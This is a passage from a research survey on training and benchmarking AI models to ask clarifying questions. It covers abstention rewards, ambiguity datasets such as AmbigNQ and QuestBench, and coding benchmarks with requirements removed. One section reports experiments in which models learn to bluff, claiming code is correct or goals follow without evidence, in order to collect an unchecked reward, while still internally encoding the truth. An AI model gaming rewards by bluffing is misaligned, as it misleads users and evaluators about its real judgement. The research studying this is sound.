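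Kalai and colleagues propose an equivalent rule for benchmarks, under which a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Adding *t*/(1 − *t*) to every score and multiplying by 1 − *t* turns this into a fixed reward of *t* for abstaining. GRPO computes the same advantages under either rule because it standardizes the rewards in each group. Wei and colleagues use rewards of +1, 0 and −1, which is this rule with *t* = 0.5. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) writes their reward with an adjustable value for abstaining, so a developer can set the threshold.

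The trouble is that *p* mixes two kinds of doubt. Let *m* be the probability that the user meant the likeliest reading, and *s* the probability that the model gets the answer right once it knows the reading, so *p* = *m* × *s*. A clear reply from the user raises the chance of success from *m* × *s* to *s*, a gain of *s*(1 − *m*). The table shows how *p* and this gain can diverge when *t* is 0.5.

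| Task | *m* | *s* | *p* | What the reward favours | What a reply would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carryforward question | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Answering | 0.3 |
| A clear but hard maths problem | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Asking | 0 |
| A difficult request with two equally likely readings | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Asking | 0.3 |

The model would ask about the maths problem, where there is nothing to clarify, and guess silently at the carryforward question. Raising *t* to 0.8 would make it ask about the year, but also on every clear task where its chance of success is below 80%. The threshold makes sense for "I don't know", because a model that is probably wrong should say so whatever the reason, but a clarifying question helps only if the model is unsure because the task is ambiguous.

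Rewarding abstention reduces errors. With Llama 3.1 8B and search results, Wei and colleagues' three-way reward produced 18.8% wrong answers, compared with 47.7% for the right-or-wrong reward. But accuracy also fell from 52.2% to 44.4%, so the model abstained on some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

Fixed rewards can also teach a model to abstain on everything. *KARL* (2026) found that this can happen with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so training favours abstaining. Once every response in a group abstains, learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

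### When equal payoffs end in opposite behaviour

Comparing *p* with *t* treats *p* as fixed, but a model's success rate changes as it trains. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the effect of that change, mostly on tasks where bluffing earns a guaranteed reward. In one such task, the model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply a counterexample (an input on which the function fails), and it earns *r* only if a checker confirms the counterexample. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* without any check, because tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it's right.

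One of the functions should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but the buggy version multiplies by n − 2 instead of n − 1. A valid counterexample is the progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, where the function gives 7 as the fifth term instead of 9. A model that bluffs by calling the function correct always earns *b*. If an accepted counterexample earns *r* and the checker accepts a share *p* of the model's counterexamples, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, so the model should keep making honest attempts when *pr*/*b* is above 1.

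Most of the experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language. The model gets some facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. It earns 1 for a valid proof that the goal follows, *b* for answering that it follows without a valid proof, and *r* for answering that it doesn't follow and listing everything that does. Honesty here is the share of underivable goals that the model labels as underivable.

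Bottman and Oblomkov compared two rewards for the honest verdict. The *checker* gives a reward of *r* only when the supporting evidence is valid. The *lottery* ignores the evidence and gives *r* at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. Both give the same average reward at the start, but the checker rewards valid attempts more than invalid ones, so the model gets better at producing them. The lottery doesn't favor valid attempts, so it doesn't train the model to improve.

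Suppose *pr*/*b* starts at 0.95, so that bluffing earns slightly more reward. Honest attempts begin to disappear under both the checker and the lottery. Under the checker, the remaining attempts also become more successful, and honesty recovers if *pr*/*b* passes 1 before they run out. In the Datalog task with proofs two levels deep, all four lottery runs collapsed. All four checker runs at 0.95 fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 training steps. Their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87.

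Further below the threshold, the checker may not work fast enough. With proofs three levels deep and a ratio of 0.92, the three checker runs fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended at 20% to 47%, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less. Across the nine matched pairs that started with a ratio below 1, five checker runs stayed honest, two ended in between and two collapsed, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

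The table shows the checker's results in seven conditions. A run survives if honesty ends at 60% or more and collapses if it ends at 20% or less. "Sharpened" models had first trained on a reward given only for valid evidence.

| Task | Starting *p* | Nearest ratio at which all runs collapse | Nearest ratio at which all runs survive | Number of runs at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2, 4 |
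| Datalog, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1, 1 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1, 2 |
| Datalog, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 | –, 3 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1, 1 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1, 1 |
| Abstention on grade-school maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2, 1 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, but some came close on the way. Programs that really are correct reward the verdict "correct", and this also pushes the model toward saying it about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov call that extra pull κ and show that, to a first approximation, a training step raises honesty only when

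$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward the cases on which the model still gives both verdicts. κ is large at first and shrinks as the model settles on the correct programs. The code runs at a ratio of 1.25 therefore fell almost to zero honesty and were still recovering when training ended.

The reward for finding bugs can also be too high. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Too high a reward for clarifying questions might similarly lead models to ask them when the task is already clear.

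Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous ratio under the checker and reducing it once the model has improved. On two-level Datalog, a model trained at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps stayed at least 89% honest after they cut the ratio to 0.95. On three-level Datalog, sharpened models stayed at least 67% honest at a payoff that had reduced the original model's honesty to 15% or less.

The collapsed models still encoded which goals were derivable. A simple classifier, fitted to the two-level model's internal activations before training, could still distinguish derivable from underivable goals in all ten collapsed models that Bottman and Oblomkov tested.

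The abstention runs directly test the fixed reward for abstaining. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right on 70% of the problems it answered. With a reward equivalent to *t* = 0.75, it kept answering, even though *t* was slightly higher than its success rate. At *t* = 0.90, both runs ended with the model answering at most 3% of the problems. The problems in these runs were clear, so a model that earned the same reward for asking questions would have had nothing useful to ask.

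The experiments used models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and most of the limits in the table are based on a single run. Bottman and Oblomkov also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold.

They didn't test ambiguous requests, but their comparison suggests what would happen with one. If nothing in the carryforward question hints at the year, a checker rewards a guess much as the lottery does. Even if a model reads the table perfectly, its chance of a match can't exceed the share of tasks in which the writer meant the more common year. The reward favours a silent guess on every such task when *t* is below that share, and asking every time when *t* is above it.

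## Question-answering datasets built around ambiguity

An answer key with one answer per question doesn't show the question's other possible readings. To reward or test a model for anything besides matching that answer, researchers need questions already labeled with their possible readings. They built the first such datasets for question answering, where answers are short and easy to compare.

### Building and scoring AmbigNQ

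For AmbigQA, Min and colleagues took questions that people had typed into Google and paid crowdworkers to find every answer Wikipedia supports. Their dataset, AmbigNQ, has 14,042 questions. One asks when the movie *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. The ambiguity is easy to miss without reading the Wikipedia page, which gives 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for the release in cinemas.

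A worker received the question and a search box limited to English Wikipedia, and listed all the plausible answers. If there were several, the worker rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as few words as possible, so that each version had only one right answer. Here the two versions end in "come out at the Odeon Leicester Square?" and "come out in cinemas?" For the 4,006 development and test questions, a second worker did the same independently, and a third checked both lists unless they matched exactly. Only one worker annotated each of the 10,036 training questions, and nobody checked the annotations.

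A model taking the test has to produce the same kind of list. Suppose it gives *m* pairs of rewritten question and answer, and the reference has *n*. Pair *i* scores cᵢ = 0 if its answer isn't in the reference. Otherwise cᵢ is a number up to 1 that measures how closely the rewritten question resembles the reference version. Precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1, follow from the total:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{m} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{n} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

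The simplest version of the score ignores the rewriting and gives every correct answer a 1. A model that replies only "16 November 2001" then has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67, while a model that gives both dates has an F1 of 1. A model that silently picks one answer therefore loses points even when its choice is reasonable.

On BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, copying the original question unchanged scored 47.4, while the trained rewriting model scored only 40.1, when both were given the right answers. Min and colleagues therefore added a measure for the rewritten questions that compares only the words added to and deleted from the original question. Copying scores 0 on this measure, and the trained model scored 19.2.

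Systems in 2020 mostly gave only one answer, even when a question had several. In a sample of 50 development questions, 28 had several answers, and the best system gave only one answer, a correct one, to 15 of those. Ambiguity was also hard for a model to detect from the wording. A classifier that saw only the question correctly judged whether it was ambiguous 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label.

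### From lists of answers to clarification turns

ASQA, a benchmark from 2022, replaces the list of short answers with one long answer that summarizes them. In *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2023) generated a large database of unambiguous questions from Wikipedia and matched the user's question to those. This method retrieved more varied passages and improved recall on ASQA by a relative 15%.

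The dataset behind *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* supplies clarifying questions to ask a user who has one reading in mind. Neither of the previous two designs includes such a user. InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, drafted the questions, and people revised them where necessary.

Abg-CoQA and PACIFIC place ambiguous questions within conversations, which are about text passages in Abg-CoQA and about financial tables and text in PACIFIC. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, reproduce a PACIFIC conversation about a dairy company. The user asks for net sales "from cream and other", the assistant asks which year, and the user wants both 2018 and 2019. The user then asks, "How about ProBugs Kefir?" A model that judged this question by its words alone would ask for the year again, but the assistant answers for both years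 because the user's earlier reply also covers this question.

Search queries can be vaguer than any of these. Min and colleagues contrast their questions with single keywords such as "dinosaur", which don't show what the person wants to know. ClariQ (2020) extends earlier research on such queries to conversation, where a system may ask one or more follow-up questions to narrow the search. Its predecessor, Qulac, had shown that a well-chosen question can improve the search results.

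According to *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), CLAMBER (2024) sorts ambiguous requests into eight categories in three groups: problems of language, gaps in the model's knowledge, and information missing from the request. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is a lexical ambiguity, because Georgia is both a country and an American state. "How should I organize my desk?" fits two categories, "what" and "whom". Lee and colleagues object that such overlap leaves annotators with no principled way to choose, and that a truncated query such as "what is the" fits none of the eight categories.

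### QuestBench and provably right questions

In the conversational datasets, somebody chose the reference clarifying question, and another might have worked as well. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids this by using tasks with a precise logical form. For example, "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?" becomes y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1. Asking how many eggs she started with settles the answer, but asking how many she ate doesn't help because the problem already gives that number.

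Each task in QuestBench consists of variables, constraints that connect them, some known values and a target variable. The task is underspecified if the constraints and known values don't determine the target. A set of variables is *sufficient* if learning their values would determine it. In QuestBench, the model is asked for a clarifying question only when a single variable is sufficient. A program can verify this, so the model's choice from a list of possible questions is provably right or wrong.

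The logic tasks give rules about an imaginary Alice ("If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn") and some of her properties. The model has to find the one further property that would determine, for example, whether she is pleasant. In the planning tasks, the model knows only part of the starting arrangement of some blocks and has to ask for the fact that determines the shortest sequence of moves. Some planning tasks need no question, and the list of choices includes asking nothing. The mathematics tasks are grade-school problems, written in words or as equations, with one number missing.

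The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each model picked a correct question when it was given no worked examples and was not prompted to reason step by step. The last row gives the result for a conventional search program that works through at most ten levels of dependencies.

| System | Logic | Planning | Mathematics, equations | Mathematics, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
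| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.1 | 19.8 | 48.3 | 77.8 |
| Search program | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

The best models reached 40 to 50% on logic and planning and over 90% on mathematics. Problem size probably explains much of the difference. Logic tasks have 38 variables on average, compared with 3.5 for mathematics tasks, and most models did worse on logic as the number of variables and the depth of the search grew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's planning score also rose from 7.5% to 34.0% when the prompt told it to reason step by step.

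Li, Kim and Wang also checked whether the models failed to find the right question because they couldn't do the task. They restored the missing value and kept only the tasks that a model then solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved from 47.3% to 53.8% on planning. It stayed at 37.4% on logic, where no tasks were removed because it had solved a completed version of each of the 1,150. The researchers take this as a sign that solving a problem and finding what is missing from it are partly separate skills. The test is weak for logic, though, because the answer is only true or false. A task also counted as solved if the model got any one of its completed versions right, so some lucky guesses will have counted as solutions.

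All of these scores date from June 2024 to March 2025, and developers have since replaced every model in the table. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to problems with several missing values, using 5,251 problems in five domains. Each problem comes in versions that start with the same information but have different answers, so a model can't succeed by always guessing the most likely answer. The models tested rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one, but they tended to underestimate how much was missing. Even when told how many values they needed, they seldom identified all of them if there were two or more. They usually did better when they could read each reply before asking the next question than when they had to ask everything at once.

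The same project shows how much guessing can inflate an ordinary score. On MediQ, a medical benchmark in which the model is supposed to question the patient, a 30-billion-parameter model answered 60 to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete opening information alone.

### Asking, and then using the reply

After asking a clarifying question, a model still has to use the reply to answer correctly. Su and Healey measured the two steps separately on PACIFIC, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B before and after supervised fine-tuning. They first recorded whether the model asked on ambiguous turns and answered on clear ones. They then measured how often the final answer was correct on the turns where the model had made the right choice. GPT-4o played the user and judged the answers.

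| | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous turns on which the model asked | 0.3% | 68.1% | 5.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct final answers, where it asked | 0% | 28.4% | 0% | 18.0% |
| Correct final answers, all ambiguous turns | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Correct answers on clear turns, where it answered directly | 31.9% | 38.0% | 23.5% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning taught both models to ask on most ambiguous turns, but they still gave the wrong final answer most of the time. Su and Healey conclude that the main obstacle is now using the reply to a clarifying question. Adding invented conversation turns to the training data helped a little. One extra turn raised Llama's overall accuracy from 34% to 38%, and the gains mostly levelled off after that.

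However, the 28.4% and 18.0% reflect both badly aimed questions and misused replies. If the model's question didn't match the reference question, the simulated user replied only "irrelevant", which gave the model nothing useful to work with.

Both models also struggled with the tables when nothing was ambiguous. If Llama had answered as well after asking as it did on clear turns, its accuracy on ambiguous turns would have been 0.681 × 38.0%, or about 26%. If it had asked on every ambiguous turn but answered no better than before, its accuracy would have been 28.4%. Llama therefore had slightly more to gain from asking more often than from answering better. For Qwen the two figures are about 25% and 18%, so it had more to gain from answering better, which is closer to Su and Healey's conclusion.

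### What the share of ambiguous items teaches

The datasets differ greatly in how often a clarifying question is the right response. Li and colleagues, who train their CIGAsk method on three of them, report that 16% of the training data is ambiguous in PACIFIC, 22% in Abg-CoQA and 79% in AmbigNQ. Min and colleagues reported 47% for AmbigNQ, and the original training set has 10,036 items, while Li and colleagues have 19,244. Li and colleagues may have counted each reading of a question as a separate item. Based on Min and colleagues' figures, that would give at least 18,000 items, over 70% of them from ambiguous questions.

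A model trained on one of these datasets learns how common ambiguity is in it, as well as what ambiguity looks like. Suppose a feature of the wording is equally strong evidence of ambiguity in two datasets, one with 16% ambiguous questions and the other with 79%. Before seeing the feature, the odds of ambiguity are 0.16/0.84, or 0.19, in the first dataset and 0.79/0.21, or 3.76, in the second. By Bayes' rule, the feature multiplies both odds by the same factor, so if it raises the probability of ambiguity to 50% in the first dataset, it raises it to about 95% in the second. A model that has learned the lower rate will therefore ask too rarely on the second dataset, and one that has learned the higher rate will ask too often on the first.

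The share of ambiguous items also affects how well a model can score without ever asking a clarifying question. Not asking is the right choice on 84% of PACIFIC's training items and, by Li and colleagues' count, on 21% of AmbigNQ's. Before fine-tuning, Su and Healey's Llama almost never asked, but it still chose correctly between asking and answering on 81% of all turns.

Li and colleagues gave their PACIFIC-trained model 500 questions from NQ-Open, the source of AmbigNQ's questions, and it asked for clarification on 9.4% of them. They present this as restraint, but Min and colleagues counted over half of such questions as ambiguous. By that count, the model asked about fewer than one in five of the ambiguous questions, even if it never asked about a clear one. The low share of ambiguous questions in PACIFIC may be only part of the reason, since the model also went from questions about a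 table to questions with no document, and the labels could also be at fault.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Whether AmbigNQ counts a question as ambiguous depends partly on how hard the workers looked for answers. The share of questions with several answers is 47% in the training set and 51% in the development set, and Min and colleagues attribute the lower training figure to having only one worker per question. Each development question had two workers, whose answer lists matched with an F1 of only 60.8. Checkers then changed the answers to 24% of questions. On a sample of 50 checked questions, the workers and the researchers agreed with an F1 of 89.0. So people mostly agree about an answer once they see it, but they don't reliably find the same answers when working alone.

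Lee and colleagues disagree with this definition of ambiguity. They count a question as ambiguous only if two of its valid answers can't both be true under a single interpretation, as with Tbilisi and Atlanta for the capital of Georgia. Locations at different levels of detail count as one answer, so "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't ambiguous even though Rome and Italy are both correct. A band and its singer also count as one answer, although Min and colleagues had used a song credited to both a group and its lead singer to illustrate ambiguity.

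Lee and colleagues applied the rule to 1,679 AmbigNQ questions. They changed 206 labels from ambiguous to unambiguous, about a third of the original "ambiguous" labels, and 15 the other way, which left 414 ambiguous questions. A model rewarded for asking a clarifying question whenever the original label was "ambiguous" would have earned part of its reward for unnecessary questions like "Do you mean the city or the country?"

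Their own labels look more consistent. Two of the researchers independently labelled 150 queries and agreed on 88% (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81). But 50 of those queries were fragments, random keystrokes or questions like "who sings this". These are easy to recognize, so agreement on well-formed questions was probably lower.

Neither set of labels records how likely each reading is. Lee and colleagues count "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" as ambiguous because the family appeared in a short in 1987 and in its own prime-time show in 1989. Most people who ask presumably mean the show, so a clarifying question would seldom be worth asking. It is hard to say how common such lopsided cases are. Min and colleagues looked at 15 questions on which their system gave just one of the correct answers. They judged that the system had given the likeliest answer to 4 of them, and saw no good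 argument for one answer over the rest in the other 11.

Readings also go out of date. For "When does the new family guy season come out?", Min and colleagues told workers to write a version for up to three of the latest seasons before 1 January 2018, which gave seasons 14, 15 and 16. Someone who asks today means a later season. "The new season" usually has only one sensible reading at any given time, so a model that knows the date has no reason to ask which season the user means. Lee and colleagues began with 2,000 questions and dropped 321 because their answers change over time, then corrected wrong or outdated answers to 73 of the rest.

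## Coding benchmarks with requirements removed

Programming tasks avoid some of these labeling problems, because a coding benchmark already pairs a complete description with tests that check the result. If researchers delete a requirement from the description and keep the tests, they know which detail is missing and so what a good clarifying question would be about.

Benchmark designers have to make sure a model can't recover the removed requirement from the rest of the description, the surrounding code or its memory of the original task.

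### Short programs

The `incr_list` rewrites come from HumanEvalComm. Wu and Fard made it by modifying all 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. Each problem has an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version, and some also have versions that combine two of these flaws, for a total of 762 descriptions. The tested models could reply with code or questions, and Wu and Fard counted any first reply without code as a question. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and the tested model then wrote its program.

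The five models asked clarifying questions about 5% to 38% of the altered descriptions. ChatGPT (also GPT-3.5) asked them for 14% and solved 31% of the problems, down from 66% with the original descriptions. It asked questions for 32% of the incomplete descriptions but only 6% of the ambiguous or contradictory ones.

The scores of the other four models may be too high, because GPT-3.5 sometimes revealed the missing detail to a model that hadn't asked for it. Graduate students checked a sample by hand and found that GPT-3.5 did this after 33% to 41% of the four models' replies that contained no question, compared with under 1% of ChatGPT's.

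Wu and Fard also had ChatGPT write a program, look for questions to ask about it and then rewrite it. It asked questions about 73% of the modified descriptions and solved 40%. But on the original problems, its score fell from 66% to 27%, because it often asked about descriptions that were already complete and only code in the first reply counted. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) instead fine-tuned a model to ask. On a later version of the benchmark, this model asked about 64% of the descriptions, and 52% of its responses contained good questions.

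A fixed script can prevent such leaks. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 750 programming tasks in three ways, by removing the goal, removing technical constraints or replacing a precise term with a vague one. In one task, the rewrite omits the sentence "The list must be sorted descending." If the model asks about the order, the scripted reply is "Sort it descending."

ClarEval's instructions encourage models to ask questions, and all of its 2,250 rewritten descriptions are ambiguous, so the benchmark measures how well models ask but not whether they can tell when a question is needed. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing constraints, on average by turn 1.5, because it tended to ask several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, on average by turn 2.4. It often asked about one detail and identified another it needed only after getting the answer.

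Without clarification, GPT-4o solved 9% of ClarEval's rewritten tasks, compared with 89% once it had the missing information. This is a much larger drop than ChatGPT's on HumanEvalComm, even though GPT-4o is better at programming. The most likely explanation is that ClarEval's rewrites remove more information, so the size of the drop depends as much on the rewriting as on the model.

To build *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students removed one to three details from each of 419 recent competition problems, without adding any text, and wrote a question and an answer for each missing detail. A model needed to ask about 1.65 questions per problem on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, GPT-5 asked 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3.2 asked 1.54. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the complete problems and 41.1% of the shortened ones. When a problem had two missing details, the best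 model asked about both only 8% of the time. Turning on reasoning didn't make Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask more, and its score on the shortened problems fell from 38.2% to 34.3%.

Fang and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call the turn-discounted key question rate. For a model that asks *n* questions about a task with *K* gaps, it is

$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

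where hᵢ is 1 if question *i* matches a gap that the model hasn't yet asked about, and 0 otherwise. The highest score was DeepSeek's 0.30. A model that asks about one of three gaps and then stops scores a perfect 1, so the measure rewards well-aimed early questions and not thoroughness. A separate measure penalizes stopping too soon.

Some of the deletions don't seem to remove information that the model needed. One problem describes a stack of 100 cards and up to 100 instructions, each of which adds a card or removes the top one. The students deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card. A model then wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the deletion. But a stack that starts with 100 cards can't run out before the last of 100 instructions, so the remaining text already ruled out removing a card from an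 empty stack. In another problem, the students removed an example in which ABC becomes ABCBA, and the model produced ABCCBA. If they removed nothing else, the description still asked for a "shortest palindrome". In both cases the model needed to read the description more carefully, and a clarifying question would have wasted the user's time.

### Shortened bug reports

Vijayvargiya and colleagues built Ambig-SWE from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 real Python projects. Human annotators had already judged that these reports specified their tasks well enough. The researchers told GPT-4o to summarize each report so that it conveyed the general problem but left out too much for an agent to solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words.

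One summary describes a method that fails on byte input in Python 3, while a similar method handles both text and binary data. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method had the problem, and the simulated user replied that it was `Header.fromstring`.

The main experiment compares three settings. In the Full setting, the agent gets the original report and the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask questions. In the Hidden setting, it gets only the summary and also can't ask questions. In the Interaction setting, it gets the summary and can question GPT-4o, which plays the user and has the original report, the discussion and a list of the files that need changes.

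The prompt in the Interaction setting told the agent that the user had hidden details and required it to ask for them, in at most three exchanges. Qwen 3 Coder tended to skip this step, so its prompt included a separate phase in which it could only ask questions. The experiment therefore measures what agents gain from asking when they are required to.

Every model resolved significantly more issues in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden setting, with relative gains of up to 74%. A gain of that size would take a model from 20% to about 35%. In the Interaction setting, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full-setting score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

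The table shows the results in the Interaction setting, split by whether the agent obtained the location of a file that needed changes. The last column combines the two rates, weighted by how often each case occurred.

| Model | Obtained a file location | Resolved without it | Resolved with it | Resolved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 60.8% | 67.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 18.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
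| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9.0% | 37.9% | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 36.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30.7% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

Elsewhere the paper gives overall rates of 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures contradict the table, where both models did better than that both with and without a file location.

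Agents that asked for file locations had help that the original report in the Full setting didn't provide, so the 89% and 80% may slightly overstate how much of the missing information the agents recovered. The effect on Claude Sonnet 4 was probably small, since it rarely obtained a location and did nearly as well without one. Its gain over the Hidden setting is less certain than the other models' because Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 issues in that setting to save money.

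Asking more questions didn't guarantee a better result. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but they got about the same amount of new information. The Claude Sonnet models usually searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen asked right away, and after learning where a file was, it often searched for the file anyway.

### Noticing that something is missing

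In a second experiment, the agent got either the original report or the summary and could decide whether to ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried three prompts. In the neutral prompt, they allowed the agent to ask if anything was unclear. In the moderate one, they told it to check carefully for missing details, and in the strong one, they told it that its success depended on having those details. An agent that always asks, or never asks, makes the right choice 50% of the time.

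| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, moderate | Accuracy, strong | Failed to ask, best prompt | Asked needlessly, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 9% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 31% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
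| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The two best scores, 89% and 84%, depend on picking the right prompt for each model. With the neutral prompt, the same models scored 74% and 60%. Stronger encouragement made DeepSeek-V2 ask less often, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

Even the 89% probably overstates how well Claude Sonnet 4 recognizes when to ask. The summaries are much shorter than the original reports and contain little code, so an agent could do well just by asking whenever a report is short. It would be harder to find one missing decision in a long, detailed report, or a gap that shows up only once work has begun, as in HiL-Bench.

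One possible remedy is to have one agent check the task for missing information and another write the code, as Edwards and Schuster (2026) did in *Ask or Assume?*. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no further training, this arrangement resolved 69.4% of underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this method and direct prompting both often miss necessary questions on ClarifyCodeBench. The CONTRA method first looks for many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the program does, much like the value-of-information rule. In its developers' own tests, with a limit of five questions, CONTRA had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

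### When the model remembers the original task

A model that saw the original bug report during training may be able to fill in a missing detail from that report. In one Ambig-SWE issue, a program must work out the century of a two-digit year. Given only the summary, Qwen 3 Coder cited internet and operating-system standards from memory, identified the program's cutoff of 70 as the problem and fixed it correctly without exploring much of the code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned software standards well, but they also list data leakage as a possible reason why some models do well in the Hidden setting, and the transcript is consistent with both explanations.

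In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified and reported that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. On a problem with such tests, a model may fail even after the user gives it a complete and accurate reply, but it would pass if it remembered the original fix.

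Clarifying questions can look less useful than they are when an agent has memorized some of the fixes. Suppose an agent resolves 20% of unfamiliar issues from the summary and 35% after asking, a relative gain of 75%. If it has also memorized the fixes for one-fifth of all the issues and resolves those whether or not it asks, its overall scores become 36% and 48%. The relative gain falls to 33%, although questions help just as much on unfamiliar issues. An agent that has memorized a fix also has no reason to ask, so a test of whether it notices missing information will mark it wrong for not asking.

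ClarifyCodeBench carries the same risk because the original problems are public. Fang and colleagues favored recent ones but warn that some models may still have seen them. Memory probably helps more when the rewritten task is still recognizable. HumanEval has been public since 2021, yet GPT-4o solved only 9% of ClarEval's rewritten tasks without clarification. An Ambig-SWE agent, by contrast, can read the project's entire code as it stood when someone reported the bug, and that code is a strong reminder of the original issue.

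HumanEvalComm, ClarEval, ClarifyCodeBench and Ambig-SWE all keep the original requirement as the correct one. If researchers changed the requirement and the tests before removing the requirement from the description, a remembered answer would fail. For example, the new requirement might be to sort the list in ascending order, and only a model that asked would reliably find out.

### New software for paying clients

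To avoid public problems, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Clar* from 100 privately commissioned software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read the clients' first requests and their conversations with freelancers to work out what each client needed, including details the conversation only implied. Astra and human contributors then wrote the tests together.

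The paper illustrates the idea with a made-up request for a program that handles refunds. The first request leaves out which cancellations qualify for a refund, so the agent has to ask. The tests would then check how the finished program handles cancellations that qualify and those that don't.

The agent can ask a simulated client any number of questions, but must then build the software without further contact. A separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, answers roughly five questions about the requirements. Using a copy prevents these questions from revealing anything to the agent that writes the code.

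Li, Wang and colleagues tested two of the cheaper models with different amounts of information. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which every test passed.

| Model | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

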